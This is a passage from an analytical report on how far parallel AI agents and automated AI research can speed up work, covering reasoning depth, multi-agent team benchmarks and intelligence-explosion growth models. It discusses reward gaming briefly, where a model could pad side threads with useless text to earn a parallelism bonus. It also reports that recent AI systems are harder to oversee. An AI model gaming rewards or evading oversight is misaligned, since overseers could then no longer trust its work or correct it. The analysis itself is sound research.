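| 2–3 | 31.0% | 88.4% | 53.8% | 94.8% |
| 4–6 | 21.7% | 85.1% | 18.0% | 91.5% |
| 7 or more | 15.4% | 82.7% | 7.1% | 92.9% |

As problems get deeper, accuracy falls steeply without written reasoning but hardly changes with it. Only 14 GSM8K problems had seven or more steps, so the 7.1% is a single correct answer. The models hadn't simply memorized the solutions, because written reasoning still raised accuracy by 60 to 65 points on GSM8K problems with new names and numbers.

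The number of steps is a rough estimate, based on counting equations or calculator operations. Kurtulush also gives figures by depth for a set of programming problems, but they are inconsistent with the overall score. Qwen-2.5-32B solved 62% of these problems without written reasoning, yet no depth group is above 29%.

A bigger difficulty is that written reasoning gives a model more total computation as well as a longer chain, and Kurtulush acknowledges that the experiment can't separate the two. The majority-vote comparisons cited in support of the Serial Scaling Hypothesis do hold the total amount of text constant, and they also favour the long chain. Together, these results make it likely that depth matters apart from total computation.

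Chain of thought is slow on wide jobs because the model can write down only one result at a time. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (Xu and Sato, 2026) treats a reasoning problem as a dependency graph and counts the steps a model needs to work through it. With chain of thought, the number of steps grows with the size of the graph. In latent thought, the model feeds its internal numbers back into itself instead of turning them into words. Those numbers can hold many results at once, so the model can process a whole level of the graph in one step, and the number of steps grows only with the graph's depth.

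The tree for adding 100 numbers has 99 additions in seven rounds. Ignoring constant factors, chain of thought takes 99 steps and latent thought takes seven. Xu and Sato also prove that, under standard assumptions in complexity theory, latent thought limited to a given small number of steps can solve some problems that no chain of thought of the same length can solve.

To finish in seven steps, the latent model in the proof has to grow with the size of the graph, and it repeats the calculation for the whole input at each step. Xu and Sato argue that a latent step and a chain-of-thought step take about equally long on modern chips, because chain of thought leaves processing power unused, but they don't support this with timings. The theorems also allow a different model for every input length, and they prove that suitable models exist without showing that training would find them. One advantage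 of chain of thought is that it chooses tokens at random, which lets it estimate some quantities that are too hard to count exactly.

A model that writes everything in one chain takes time proportional to the work, even when the span is much shorter. Several models writing at once could bring that time closer to the span.

### What agents gain by communicating

In *Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2025) worked out which tasks a group of transformers can speed up. In their model, the agents split a long input equally and each reads one part. At each step, an agent can write a token for itself or send one to other agents. The total number of steps corresponds to work, and the longest chain of steps corresponds to span. The researchers also count the messages.

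Two general results limit how much a group of agents can gain over a single agent. One agent can imitate a whole group by taking each member's steps in turn, so a group can't reduce the total work by more than a constant factor. A group can shorten the longest chain of dependent steps only if the number of messages grows with the input. If a fixed number of messages is enough for inputs of any length, a single agent could already do the task in a fixed number of steps.

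Looking up one fact in a long document is a task of this last kind. A transformer can compare a question with every part of its input in a single layer, so a longer document doesn't require a longer chain. Dividing the document among agents helps when it's too long for one model to read, but in this theory it doesn't make the search faster.

A group of agents can track a changing state faster than one agent can. A simple example is finding whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd or even number of 1s. One transformer has to go through the string in order, keeping a running answer. A group can divide the string, have each agent find the answer for its part, and combine the answers in pairs, as in the tree of sums. With N symbols and w agents, the longest chain has about N/w + log₂ w steps. The table applies this formula to 1,024 symbols. The last column assumes that each round of combining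 takes ten steps instead of one, because real agents send each other sentences rather than single tokens.

| Agents | Messages | Longest chain | Longest chain with ten-step rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| 32 | 31 | 37 | 82 |
| 64 | 63 | 22 | 76 |
| 128 | 127 | 15 | 78 |
| 1,024 | 1,023 | 11 | 101 |

With short messages, more agents always help a little. With longer ones, 64 agents finish sooner than 1,024.

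In the worst case, adding agents doesn't speed up the answer to a question with several linked steps. Answering "Who is the boss of the friend of George?" requires finding George's friend first. If different agents hold the two facts, the search for the boss can't start until the first agent has reported the friend's name. A question with ten links takes about ten rounds however many agents share the facts. Larger groups also do more work, because every agent searches its own facts in every round. With 100 agents, a question with ten links takes about 1,000 searches.

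Rizvi-Martel and colleagues tested these predictions on two Llama models, with instructions that specified exactly when each agent should communicate. The longest chain changed roughly as predicted, but it grew slightly when many agents exchanged many messages, because the models kept repeating the question and explaining the procedure. On linked questions, the step-by-step search usually beat a majority vote, and its advantage grew with the number of links. With only four links the vote sometimes won, probably because each round of communication is another chance to make a mistake.

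### Repeating a task and dividing it

Many systems described as multi-agent give the whole task to each of several agents and then choose one of the answers. This raises the chance of success, whereas dividing the task among the agents would shorten the time it takes.

Suppose each attempt at a task takes an agent one hour and has an independent 20% chance of success. An agent working alone needs five hours on average. If ten agents try at once, there's an 89% chance that at least one succeeds in the first hour. But adding more agents can't reduce the time below one hour.

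To finish a task sooner, agents have to divide it. Suppose one agent has a 20% chance of completing a task in an hour, which it spends on 10 minutes of planning, four searches of 10 minutes each and 10 minutes of writing. Four agents can run the searches at the same time and finish in half an hour. If dividing the task introduces no errors, their chance of success is still 20%. A user with 40 agents could have ten teams of four make separate attempts, which would give an 89% chance that at least one team succeeds within half an hour.

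Repeated attempts help this much only if someone can recognize a correct answer, for example by running a test. A majority vote is a weaker substitute. On a yes-or-no question, the majority of five independent voters will be right 68% of the time if each voter is right 60% of the time, but only 32% of the time if each is right 40% of the time.

Voting is also a poor substitute for depth. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues consider voters that each read a whole string of N 0s and 1s but can write only about log N steps of reasoning. The number of voters needed to tell whether the count of 1s is odd or even grows exponentially with some power of N. If agents instead divide the string and combine their results, N agents are enough with reasoning chains of the same length.

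### Controlled comparisons of one agent and a team

The theory assumes that agents follow an ideal plan. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, measured what happens when they organize realistic tasks themselves. The researchers, from Google and MIT, compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

- In an independent team, the agents work separately and the system joins their outputs together without comparing them.
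- In a centralized team, one agent assigns tasks to the others and checks their results.
- In a decentralized team, all the agents discuss the task in rounds.
- A hybrid team has a coordinator, but its members can also talk to each other.

The experiments used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Every design had the same tools, instructions and limit on total turns, so each member of a team had fewer turns than a single agent. The table shows average accuracy for a single agent and the relative change for the worst and best kinds of team, so a rise from 35% to 63% counts as +81%.

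| Task | Single agent | Worst team | Best team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% (independent) | +81% (centralized) |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% (independent) | +9% (decentralized) |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% (independent) | +6% (decentralized) |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | −19% (centralized) | +2% (independent) |
| Fixing software bugs | 52.2% | −15% (independent) | −2% (hybrid) |
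| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70% (independent) | −39% (hybrid) |

Averaged over all tasks and teams, the effect was almost zero (−0.3%).

The records of individual runs help explain the two extremes. In one financial task, three agents separately studied regulation and news, company filings and the effect on operations, and a coordinator combined their findings. A single agent went through the same sources in turn and made little progress on any of them. In the Minecraft task, a single agent could make a wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, moving the materials and crafting the wall. A centralized team assigned one agent to the recipe and another to the inventory, which every agent could already see, and only the third agent's job was necessary.

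These records fit the work-span model well, but Kim and colleagues didn't calculate the tasks' work and span. They gave each task a complexity score that partly reflects how sequential it is, but the scores were almost the same for the two extremes, financial analysis (0.41) and Minecraft planning (0.42). The claim that sequential dependence causes the losses therefore rests mainly on reading the runs afterwards.

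The fixed limit on turns may also have hurt the teams. If the limit is 30 turns, one agent can carry out a chain of 30 steps, while three agents sharing that limit have only 10 turns each. A user in a hurry would often pay for extra turns. The limit probably wasn't the main problem in Minecraft, at least for tasks as short as the wall.

Kim and colleagues report accuracy and token use, not speed, but the token counts limit how much time a team could have saved. At matched performance, independent teams used 1.6 times as many tokens as one agent, decentralized teams 3.6 times, centralized teams 3.9 times and hybrid teams 6.2 times. The largest teams had four agents. If every agent writes equally fast, a centralized team of four would need at least 97% of the time one agent needs, even if all four were always busy, and a hybrid team would need at least 55% more time than one agent. Only the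 independent team could be much faster, but it was the least accurate on four of the six tasks and performed worst in financial analysis.

The study also gives a rule of thumb that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time. The rule comes from a statistical model that explains only about 37% of the variation in performance on data held back for testing. The office tasks are an exception to it, since decentralized teams improved on a single agent that succeeded 63% of the time. But the same model picked the best design for 87% of held-out configurations, so it's more useful for choosing between designs than for predicting their performance.

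The study also reports that independent teams "amplified" errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for centralized teams. These figures measure the extra computation that coordination failures caused, not how often the teams failed. The teams' failure rates were only about 1.1 to 1.3 times that of a single agent.

No user took part in these tasks. A pre-registered follow-up, *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026), tested tasks in which a user does take part, and concluded that anyone who proposes a team of agents should have to show that it helps.

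### Scoring agents by their longest chain

A team of agents nearly always looks worse than one agent if developers count every step the team takes. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, used a different measure, "critical steps", to train Kimi K2.5. In this system, an orchestrator divides a task among up to 100 subagents, which work at the same time and report back. Kimi's 2026 launch announcement defines critical steps as the orchestrator's steps plus those of the slowest subagent, summed over all stages of the job.

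Suppose an orchestrator runs a search in three stages.

| Stage | Orchestrator's steps | Subagents' steps | Critical steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 10, 12 and 20 | 22 |
| 2 | 3 | 8 and 15 | 18 |
| 3 | 4 | none | 4 |

The agents take 74 steps in total, but only 44 are critical. Splitting the 20-step search into two 10-step searches would reduce the critical steps to 36, because the slowest subagent in that stage would then take 12. Splitting the 12-step search instead would leave the critical steps at 44.

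The formula assumes that each stage waits for every subagent in the stage before. *The Era of Agentic Organization*, by Microsoft researchers Chi, Dong and colleagues (2025), uses a more exact measure for its own system, AsyncThink. The system's organizer can collect each worker's result separately, and it waits only if that worker hasn't finished. This calculation is the forward pass from the critical path method. Suppose both searches in the second stage need only the result of the first 10-step search. The organizer can then continue after step 12, start the second stage after step 15, collect its last result after step 30 and finish after step 34. The simpler formula would still give 44 steps.

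Training an orchestrator to work in parallel is difficult. Kimi describes two common failures. In "serial collapse", the orchestrator reverts to using one agent at a time. In "spurious parallelism", it starts many subagents without dividing the task usefully. The training therefore includes one reward for starting subagents and another for subtasks that they finish. Both shrink to zero during training, so that eventually only success at the task is rewarded.

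On searches for large amounts of information, Kimi reports that K2.5 needed 3 to 4.5 times fewer critical steps than a single agent to reach a given level of performance. It also reports 80% less running time in internal tests, close to the 78% that a 4.5-fold speed-up would give. But the announcement doesn't give the total number of steps or tokens the subagents used. Ten agents that were busy throughout a job and finished it 4.5 times as fast as one agent would use 2.2 times as much agent time, and 100 would use 22 times as much.

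*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a review of training methods, finds that Moonshot has published too little about its data and training for outsiders to reproduce the result. The next version, K2.6, triples the limit on subagents to 300, but Kimi's *Agent Swarm Capabilities* gives the same speedup of 3 to 4.5 times. Either the company reused the old figure, or the higher limit didn't make these searches any faster.

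Similar training can work inside a single answer. Lian, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ThreadWeaver*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to split its written reasoning into parallel threads and then join them. A correct answer earns a bonus that depends on

1 − (tokens in the longest chain)/(tokens in total)

The model averaged 71.9% on six sets of mathematics problems, almost the same as the 72.2% averaged by a comparable model that reasons in one chain. The first model's longest chain was shorter by a factor of 1.14 on problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, and by a factor of 1.53 on the set with the largest reduction.

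These gains are much smaller than Kimi's, as one would expect if a mathematical argument is narrower than a search for hundreds of separate facts. But the problems may have more parallelism than the model used, because its threads can't split again and the bonus for dividing the problem stops growing once the longest chain is down to 60% of the total.

The cap is there because a model could also earn the bonus by writing useless text. If the longest chain has 800 tokens out of 1,000, the ratio is 0.2. Adding 600 pointless tokens in side threads raises it to 0.5 without saving any time. AsyncThink's reward, which depends on the average number of active workers, has a cap for the same reason. Chi and colleagues report that AsyncThink was more accurate and 28% faster on mathematics than a system whose agents each attempt the whole problem separately. This compares dividing a task with repeating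 it, so it doesn't show how much time AsyncThink saves over one agent working alone.

Critical steps can't be inflated in this way, but they don't measure wasted work. In the three-stage search, adding ten subagents to the first stage, each taking 19 steps, would raise the total steps from 74 to 264 but leave the critical steps at 44. A developer who cares about cost needs both numbers.

### Many agents at once and little time saved

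*SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared ten models as orchestrators on 400 examples of eight tasks, such as downloading files, finding the cause of a computer failure and writing long surveys. It measured the average number of subagents running at once, and how much longer each run would have taken if its parts had run in sequence.

Kimi K2.5 kept the most subagents running but saved no more time than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer. Gemini 3 Flash saved the most time with only a moderate number. Gao and colleagues attribute the difference to how well the orchestrator avoids waiting and repeated work. Their measure may overstate the time saved when agents repeat work. If ten agents all do the same one-minute job at once, the measure shows a tenfold saving because running them in sequence would take ten minutes. But one agent could have done the job in a minute.

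Claude Haiku 4.5 is the only model tested both alone and as an orchestrator. It did better as an orchestrator on six of the eight tasks. Its score rose from 16 to 40 out of 100 on questions about large collections of documents, but fell from 40 to 34 on file downloads. The orchestrator could also call on other models, so dividing the work may not account for all of the gains.

The orchestrators were generally better at dividing and assigning tasks than at combining the results. Combining is also the part most likely to become serial, since one agent has to read every report, much as hundreds of Cursor's coding agents had to queue for a single reviewer. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues suggest merging in stages instead. With 100 reports, ten agents could each combine ten, and an eleventh could combine their summaries. No agent would read more than ten documents, and the longest sequence of reading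 would fall from 100 documents to 20. However, the last agent would see only summaries, so it couldn't notice a detail that an earlier agent left out.

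## What would very large numbers of AI researchers gain?

AI companies may soon be able to run far more agents than there were members in any team described so far. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate that one leading company could run the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million researchers on its current computing power. The estimate assumes AI systems that match human experts at AI research and cost about as much to run as today's.

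OpenAI can generate roughly 10 trillion tokens a day. On a set of AI research tasks, models wrote an average of 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. If that counts as one researcher's day, OpenAI could run 20 million researchers. The estimated range allows for an error of a factor of ten either way, and it assumes that the company uses all this capacity for research and none for its customers. This gives a possible value for P, the number of workers, but not for the span.

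### Twenty rounds of thinking and training

Suppose a team is improving a training method in 20 rounds. In each round, the researchers think for two days about what to try, then train a model for five days to test it. Every round builds on the result of the last, so the project takes 20 × 7 = 140 days.

Adding more AI researchers would reduce only the T1/P term, which would not help here because the whole project is a single chain. Faster thinking would shorten the thinking on the critical path. Better judgement would remove tasks from the path, for example if the researchers could tell in advance that five of the rounds would produce nothing useful.

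| Change | Time |
|---|---|
| None | 140 days |
| A million times as many researchers | 140 days |
| Thinking 50 times faster | 100.8 days |
| Five rounds avoided | 105 days |
| Training runs twice as fast | 90 days |
| Thinking 50 times faster and five rounds avoided | 75.6 days |
| All of these | 38.1 days |

Thinking 50 times faster cuts the two days of thinking per run to about an hour, but the 20 training runs still take 100 days. Even instant thinking would save only 40 days, while making the training runs twice as fast would save 50. Extra researchers also help if they can divide the thinking between them, but they can't get the project below 100 days either.

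The same arithmetic applies wherever AI speeds up only one stage of a job. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) applies it to chip design. If engineers spend 20% of a project producing a design and AI makes that stage 20 times faster, the whole project goes only 1.235 times as fast. Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, calculates that making 40% of scientific work 90 times faster would make the whole about 65% faster. The 20% and 40% shares are illustrations, and AI may speed up the other stages too.

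Additional researchers could shorten the 20-round project if they reorganized it or speculated. Suppose each training run has three possible results, and the team prepares for every combination of results over the next five rounds. It then needs 121 runs at once, and 484 in total instead of 20. The thinking remains serial, because nobody can design the third experiment before someone has designed the second. At human speed, each batch of five rounds takes ten days of thinking and five days of training, so the project takes 60 days. With thinking 50 times faster, it takes about 21 days. Speculation therefore makes faster thinking more valuable, provided the team has enough computing power for 121 training runs at once instead of one.

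Good predictions would reduce the number of training runs needed. If the team could predict each result with 90% accuracy and ran only the path it expected, it would need 2.9 batches and 39 training runs on average, which would take about 16 days with fast thinking. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that AI systems are sometimes better than human experts at predicting which research ideas will work. Predicting a result precisely enough to design the next experiment is harder, so 90% accuracy may be unachievable for the most important experiments.

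### Trammell's ceiling on useful researchers

The economist Phil Trammell makes a more general argument in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), an article for Epoch AI based on his paper *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D*. He starts by observing that a company can make twice as many goods if it builds a second copy of its factory, but a laboratory gains almost nothing from a second team that repeats the first team's work, because a second copy of a discovery is worthless. Extra researchers are useful only if they can do different tasks at the same time and somebody can combine the results.

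Trammell gives the example of engineers trying to raise a robot factory's productivity. However many engineers join, they won't double it in the next ten minutes, because someone has to find possible improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. An accurate simulator of the production line would let the engineers test many changes at once, but someone has to build it first.

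In his model, the effective amount of research is therefore the raw research input, such as the number of researchers, or the amount that current parallelization technology can use, whichever is smaller. The table uses invented figures, in which the number of AI researchers grows tenfold each year while the number that the tools can use doubles.

| Year | Researchers available | Researchers the tools can use | Effective researchers |
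|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 100,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| 3 | 1,000,000 | 40,000 | 40,000 |

In the first year, effective research grows tenfold. After that it only doubles each year, and most of the researchers add nothing. Someone who had studied only the first year wouldn't have predicted the limit. Trammell thinks that in the past, parallelization technology improved fast enough that a shortage of researchers was usually the tighter limit.

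His ceiling is closely related to parallelism, since both measure how many workers a job can use. But parallelism is calculated for a fixed dependency graph, and a new tool can replace that graph. For example, a simulator can replace factory tests that must run one after another with tests that can run at the same time.

Trammell applies the model to a possible "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve AI research, which produces better AI systems, and progress keeps accelerating. Better algorithms let a company run more AI researchers on the same chips, and those researchers find still better algorithms. He distinguishes three cases:

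- If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as the effective research input grows, the ceiling never matters and the usual models hold.
- If it improves more slowly than that, but faster than the technology being researched, progress still explodes but takes longer to do so.
- If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely.

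He gives two reasons why AI research can't be perfectly parallel. The first is that experiments have serial depth, because many of the computations in a training run have to wait for earlier ones. Buying more chips lets a company run more experiments at once, but each experiment gets shorter only if the technology improves, for example with faster chips. The second is coordination, because a million researchers need a million useful things to do and have to learn from each other's results.

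Trammell also raises several objections to his own argument. New copies of a model start with the same knowledge and can share code and experiment logs without years of training, so switching from human to AI researchers could raise the ceiling a great deal, though only once. Each AI researcher may also become more intelligent, a gain that doesn't depend on how many there are. Today's copies tend to share biases, but companies may learn to make them more varied than a human team. He concludes that the ceiling could delay or prevent an explosion, and that hardly anyone has tried to measure that ceiling.

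### How growth models treat parallel research

Most economic models of automated research build on an equation that Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, traces to the economist Charles Jones:

speed of progress = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers, and δ is each researcher's productivity. The exponent β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find, and λ describes how well research runs in parallel. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress if λ is 1, but if λ is 0.5, doubling the speed takes four times as many researchers. Ord gives λ as at most 1, because researchers who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's work and have to coordinate.

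In the automated version, A measures how efficiently AI systems use their chips. Doubling A doubles the number of AI researchers that the same chips can run, so L grows in proportion to A. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ − β), so progress accelerates if λ > β. Researchers often call the ratio λ/β the "returns to research", or r, which makes the condition r > 1. *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, by the research organization Forethought, uses this framing.

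Chan and colleagues use λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, averages of estimates that Ho and Whitfill made for three areas of AI research. With these values, the growth rate doubles about every 2.6 doublings of A (1/0.39). Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) is more cautious, with a rough central estimate of five doublings. That corresponds to λ − β = 0.2 in the equation above, but it doesn't determine λ itself.

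*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends this kind of model to a network of research sectors, where progress in one makes research in others more productive and higher output funds more research. Growth becomes explosive if these feedback loops together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of research elsewhere produces a singularity (growth without limit in a finite time) within six years.

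An exponent of 1.40 is hard to believe as a measure of parallel research. It implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast and that having 1,000 times as many makes it about 16,000 times as fast, whereas duplicated effort would make the gains less than proportional. Computing power grew alongside the number of researchers, and Chan and colleagues warn that some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from more computing power. They also note that Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting the people who published papers in each area, which is a rough proxy.

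The ratio r can hide this problem. It is 1.4 when λ is 1.4 and β is 1, and also when λ is 0.7 and β is 0.5, and progress accelerates in both cases. But a sudden thousandfold increase in researchers would make progress about 16,000 times faster in the first case and only 126 times faster in the second. We could therefore use an estimate of r to predict correctly whether progress accelerates, but still badly misjudge what a very large number of researchers would do next month.

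### Telling a power law from a ceiling

L^λ is a power law, so it keeps rising as researchers are added, but a job with a fixed span has a limited speedup. The table compares the two for the earlier programme, which has 10,000 days of work and a span of 100 days. The first column of times uses a power law with an exponent of 0.85, and the second uses the greedy upper bound.

| Researchers | Time with the power law | Time with the span limit |
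|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 days | 10,000 days |
| 10 | 1,413 days | 1,090 days |
| 100 | 200 days | 199 days |
| 1,000 | 28 days | 110 days |
| 10,000 | 4 days | 101 days |
| 1,000,000 | 1.9 hours | 100 days |

With up to 100 researchers, the two predictions are close enough that real, noisy data would fit either. A million researchers would finish 27 years of work in a morning under the power law, but would need over three months under the span limit.

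Forethought's models extrapolate much further than this. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* assumes that, once AI can do all AI research, efficiency could still improve by a factor of a million to ten quadrillion before reaching its limits. If the number of AI researchers grew in proportion, a power law fitted to human teams would have to hold over that range.

A better test would measure how much each tenfold increase in researchers helps. Under the power law, every tenfold increase makes the team 7.1 times as fast. Under the span limit, successive tenfold increases multiply its speed by 9.2, 5.5, 1.8 and 1.09. Shrinking gains would be evidence of a ceiling, but only if the data cover a wide enough range.

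Historical data don't show whether the gains from adding researchers would follow a power law or reach a ceiling. Chan and colleagues point out that economists have tested their growth models on growth of a few percent a year, far below the rates the models are now used to predict. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists among the things still to measure the returns to research "off the balanced growth path", when research inputs and technology are not growing at steady rates. Tools for dividing research also improved throughout the historical period, so the data could fit a power law even if there was always a ceiling on what more researchers could add at that moment.

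Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as making NanoGPT, a small language model, cheaper to train, and measuring their progress over a fixed period. This would show how large a group can get before extra agents start to duplicate work, and whether better coordination tools change that limit. The fixed period matters because, over a longer one, progress also slows as ideas get harder to find, regardless of how many agents work at once.

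The test would be stronger if it also varied the deadline. Ten agents working for 100 hours and 100 agents working for 10 hours do the same total work. If they make equal progress, the span isn't yet a limit. If the larger group falls behind, either its work has serial steps that don't fit into 10 hours, or it lost time to duplication and coordination. Records of what each agent did would help distinguish these causes. Each agent would also need the same share of chips, since a queue for chips could look like a long chain of dependencies. NanoGPT is small and trains quickly, so we would learn little from even good results about research that needs training runs lasting months.

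Trammell's paper also suggests looking at the history of improvements to NanoGPT. Suppose two changes each cut training time by 10%. If they cut it by 19% together, neither depends on the other, and two teams could have found them at the same time. If one change does nothing until the other is in place, people probably had to find them in order. This analysis would be cheaper than an experiment with thousands of agents, but the history includes only the improvements that people found, and another route might have been less sequential.

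A ceiling can also come from tasks that AI can't do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models L human researchers with unlimited AI help on a share α of research tasks. The most research that they can do is equivalent to

L/(1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

researchers working without AI. Here σ, which lies between 0 and 1, measures how easily more effort on one task can make up for less on another. If AI can do 90% of tasks and σ is 0.5, the limit is 100 times the human team. If σ is close to 0, so that every task is needed in a fixed proportion, the limit is only ten times, as in Amdahl's law. Benjamin Jones's *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* likewise makes the gain depend on the share of tasks that AI performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are.

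On a graph of progress against the number of AI agents, the limit set by human tasks would look much like a span. But hiring more people raises that limit and doesn't shorten a span. Full automation removes the limit, while a five-day training run still takes five days. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough, but for the same reason, this answers only part of Trammell's objection.

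### Training runs as a serial limit

A company trains a model by adjusting its internal numbers many times, and each adjustment starts from the result of the previous one. A five-day run might consist of 100,000 adjustments that take 4.3 seconds each. More chips can make each adjustment faster or base it on more data, but they can't carry out all 100,000 at once.

Chan and colleagues report that the training runs of leading models can take three months or more, and call them the most significant slow process in AI research. In their calculation, software efficiency first doubles in 4.5 months and each later doubling takes 76% as long as the one before, so progress becomes ten times as fast within about 17 months. The third doubling takes only 2.6 months, less than a three-month training run, and the ninth takes about two weeks. From the third doubling onwards, AI researchers would therefore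 have to benefit from improvements faster than a company could train a new model from scratch at today's speed.

Forethought examined how much the time needed to train new models would slow an intelligence explosion. In its central estimate, software has to double five times before the pace of research doubles. Training must then take half as long to keep up, which a company can achieve by using a sixth doubling to train an equally capable model with half the computation. Progress still accelerates, but the acceleration takes about 20% longer.

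The delay is much larger if training runs are still long when full automation arrives. Forethought modelled this in a spreadsheet, with software at first doubling about once a month. The table shows how many months pass in the model before software improves without limit. In reality, the improvement would stop before that point.

| Software doublings before the pace doubles | No retraining | First run takes 30 days | First run takes 100 days |
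|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

Retraining roughly doubles or triples the time in each row. Forethought describes the work as a rough note. It doesn't model improvements that need no retraining, such as better tools or more efficient ways to run a model, and these would reduce the delay. It also assumes that companies can always use efficiency gains to shorten a training run. If a run has a minimum length, the delay could be much longer.

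Ord studies the effect of such a minimum. He calls the time for one trip around the feedback loop the "generation time". In the 20-round project, this is one round of seven days. He proves that progress can become infinite in a finite time only if the generation times shrink fast enough that infinitely many of them add up to a finite total. For example, 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 2, but 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … grows without limit. How much each generation improves on the last hardly matters, as long as the improvements don't shrink too fast.

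Suppose the first generation takes 100 days and each later one takes half as long as the one before. With no minimum time per generation, infinitely many would fit into 200 days. If each generation must take at least 10 days, only 21 fit into the first year.

Ord considers a minimum very likely. Some loops take seconds, such as an AI agent rewriting its own instructions, but he expects these to run out of improvements quickly unless the model behind them changes too. Other loops take months, such as finding better ways to train models from scratch, or decades, such as developing a new generation of chip-making machines.

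Progress can still be fast when each generation takes a minimum time. If each of the 21 generations doubled efficiency, the last would be about two million times as efficient as the starting point. Ord himself points out that even a constant tenfold speedup in research would deliver a decade of progress every year. The span rules out infinite speed, which few people expected. Its practical importance depends on how many generations researchers need and how short each one can get.

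### Why the span may not matter for a while

The 20-round project assumes that every round needs a five-day training run. If researchers who think 50 times faster could test each idea on a small model in five hours and finish with one full-size run, the project would take about 10 days instead of 101. Even if the final run had only a 50% chance of confirming the result and the team started again after each failure, the project would take 20 days on average. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already predict the results of some large training runs from very small ones, and that more research could improve these predictions.

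Small experiments also use fewer chips, so a company could run more of them at once. This matters because chips may limit research well before the span does. Chan and colleagues report that, on the limited data available, an intelligence explosion driven by software alone isn't possible if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. They think it's unclear whether experiments must grow this way, because small-scale results may not show what works at the largest scale.

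Companies can also shorten the tasks on the critical path. Faster chips shorten each step of a training run, and more efficient training reduces the number of steps. Researchers can keep improving a finished model with further training instead of waiting for a new one. A good simulation can replace a series of slow physical tests, as in Trammell's factory.

AI agents could coordinate with much less effort than people, because an agent that takes over a question can start with a full copy of a colleague's records. If agents could one day pass on what they have learned directly instead of writing it down, most of the effort of hand-overs might disappear, leaving the serial depth of experiments as the main limit. This still seems some way off, because the studies of agent teams discussed earlier found that today's teams lose much of their potential gain when they combine results.

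This suggests that a company could get a great deal of progress from its first million AI researchers before reaching the limit set by the span. AI research includes many questions that teams can study separately, such as how to prepare data, speed up chips or design tests. Progress on these adds up even if each question requires a long chain of dependent steps.

### Why it may matter early

Faster thinking makes everything else a larger share of the critical path. In the 20-round project, training takes 71% of the time at first and 99% once thinking is 50 times faster. A company that automates its researchers could therefore reach the serial limit suddenly, even if training time hardly mattered when people did the thinking.

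Small experiments don't solve this if important improvements appear only at full size. Chan and colleagues give the example of the transformer design, which improves performance greatly in large training runs but only slightly in small ones, so researchers who tested it only on small models might have rejected it. If many future improvements are like this, a team will have to wait for a large run in most rounds. A project with 20 such runs of three months each, one after another, would take five years.

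Research outside software has longer waits. Better chips depend on manufacturing and construction that take years. Progress in biology may depend on feedback that is slower, noisier and more expensive than a computer test. A related objection is that AI companies would need examples of every kind of job, which might take years or decades to collect. In a newsletter article on data, Forethought concludes that such shortages probably wouldn't stop progress from accelerating. Even if progress accelerates overall, a drug trial can still take as long as patients need to respond.

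Somebody also has to check the results. A day of human review in each of the 20 rounds would add 20 days to the project, however fast the AI researchers think. With Danus, checking already took longer than the search. AI checkers could shorten this, but Chan and colleagues consider reliable oversight by AI an unsolved problem and report that recent systems have become harder to oversee. A team can again avoid some of the waiting by speculating, which here means starting the next round before the check is finished. This is riskier when the unchecked result is a new AI system that the team uses for its own research.

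Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider requiring adequate safety measures before a company continues development, or limiting how much AI capabilities can increase in a given period. Such rules would be meant to set a minimum time that extra researchers can't reduce.

These arguments are strongest for new models trained from scratch, hardware and experimental science, and weaker for software improvements that a company can test in hours and use at once. A very large number of AI researchers would therefore probably speed up this kind of software work first, and how much progress they make this way depends on how soon such improvements run out.

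### What laboratories disclose

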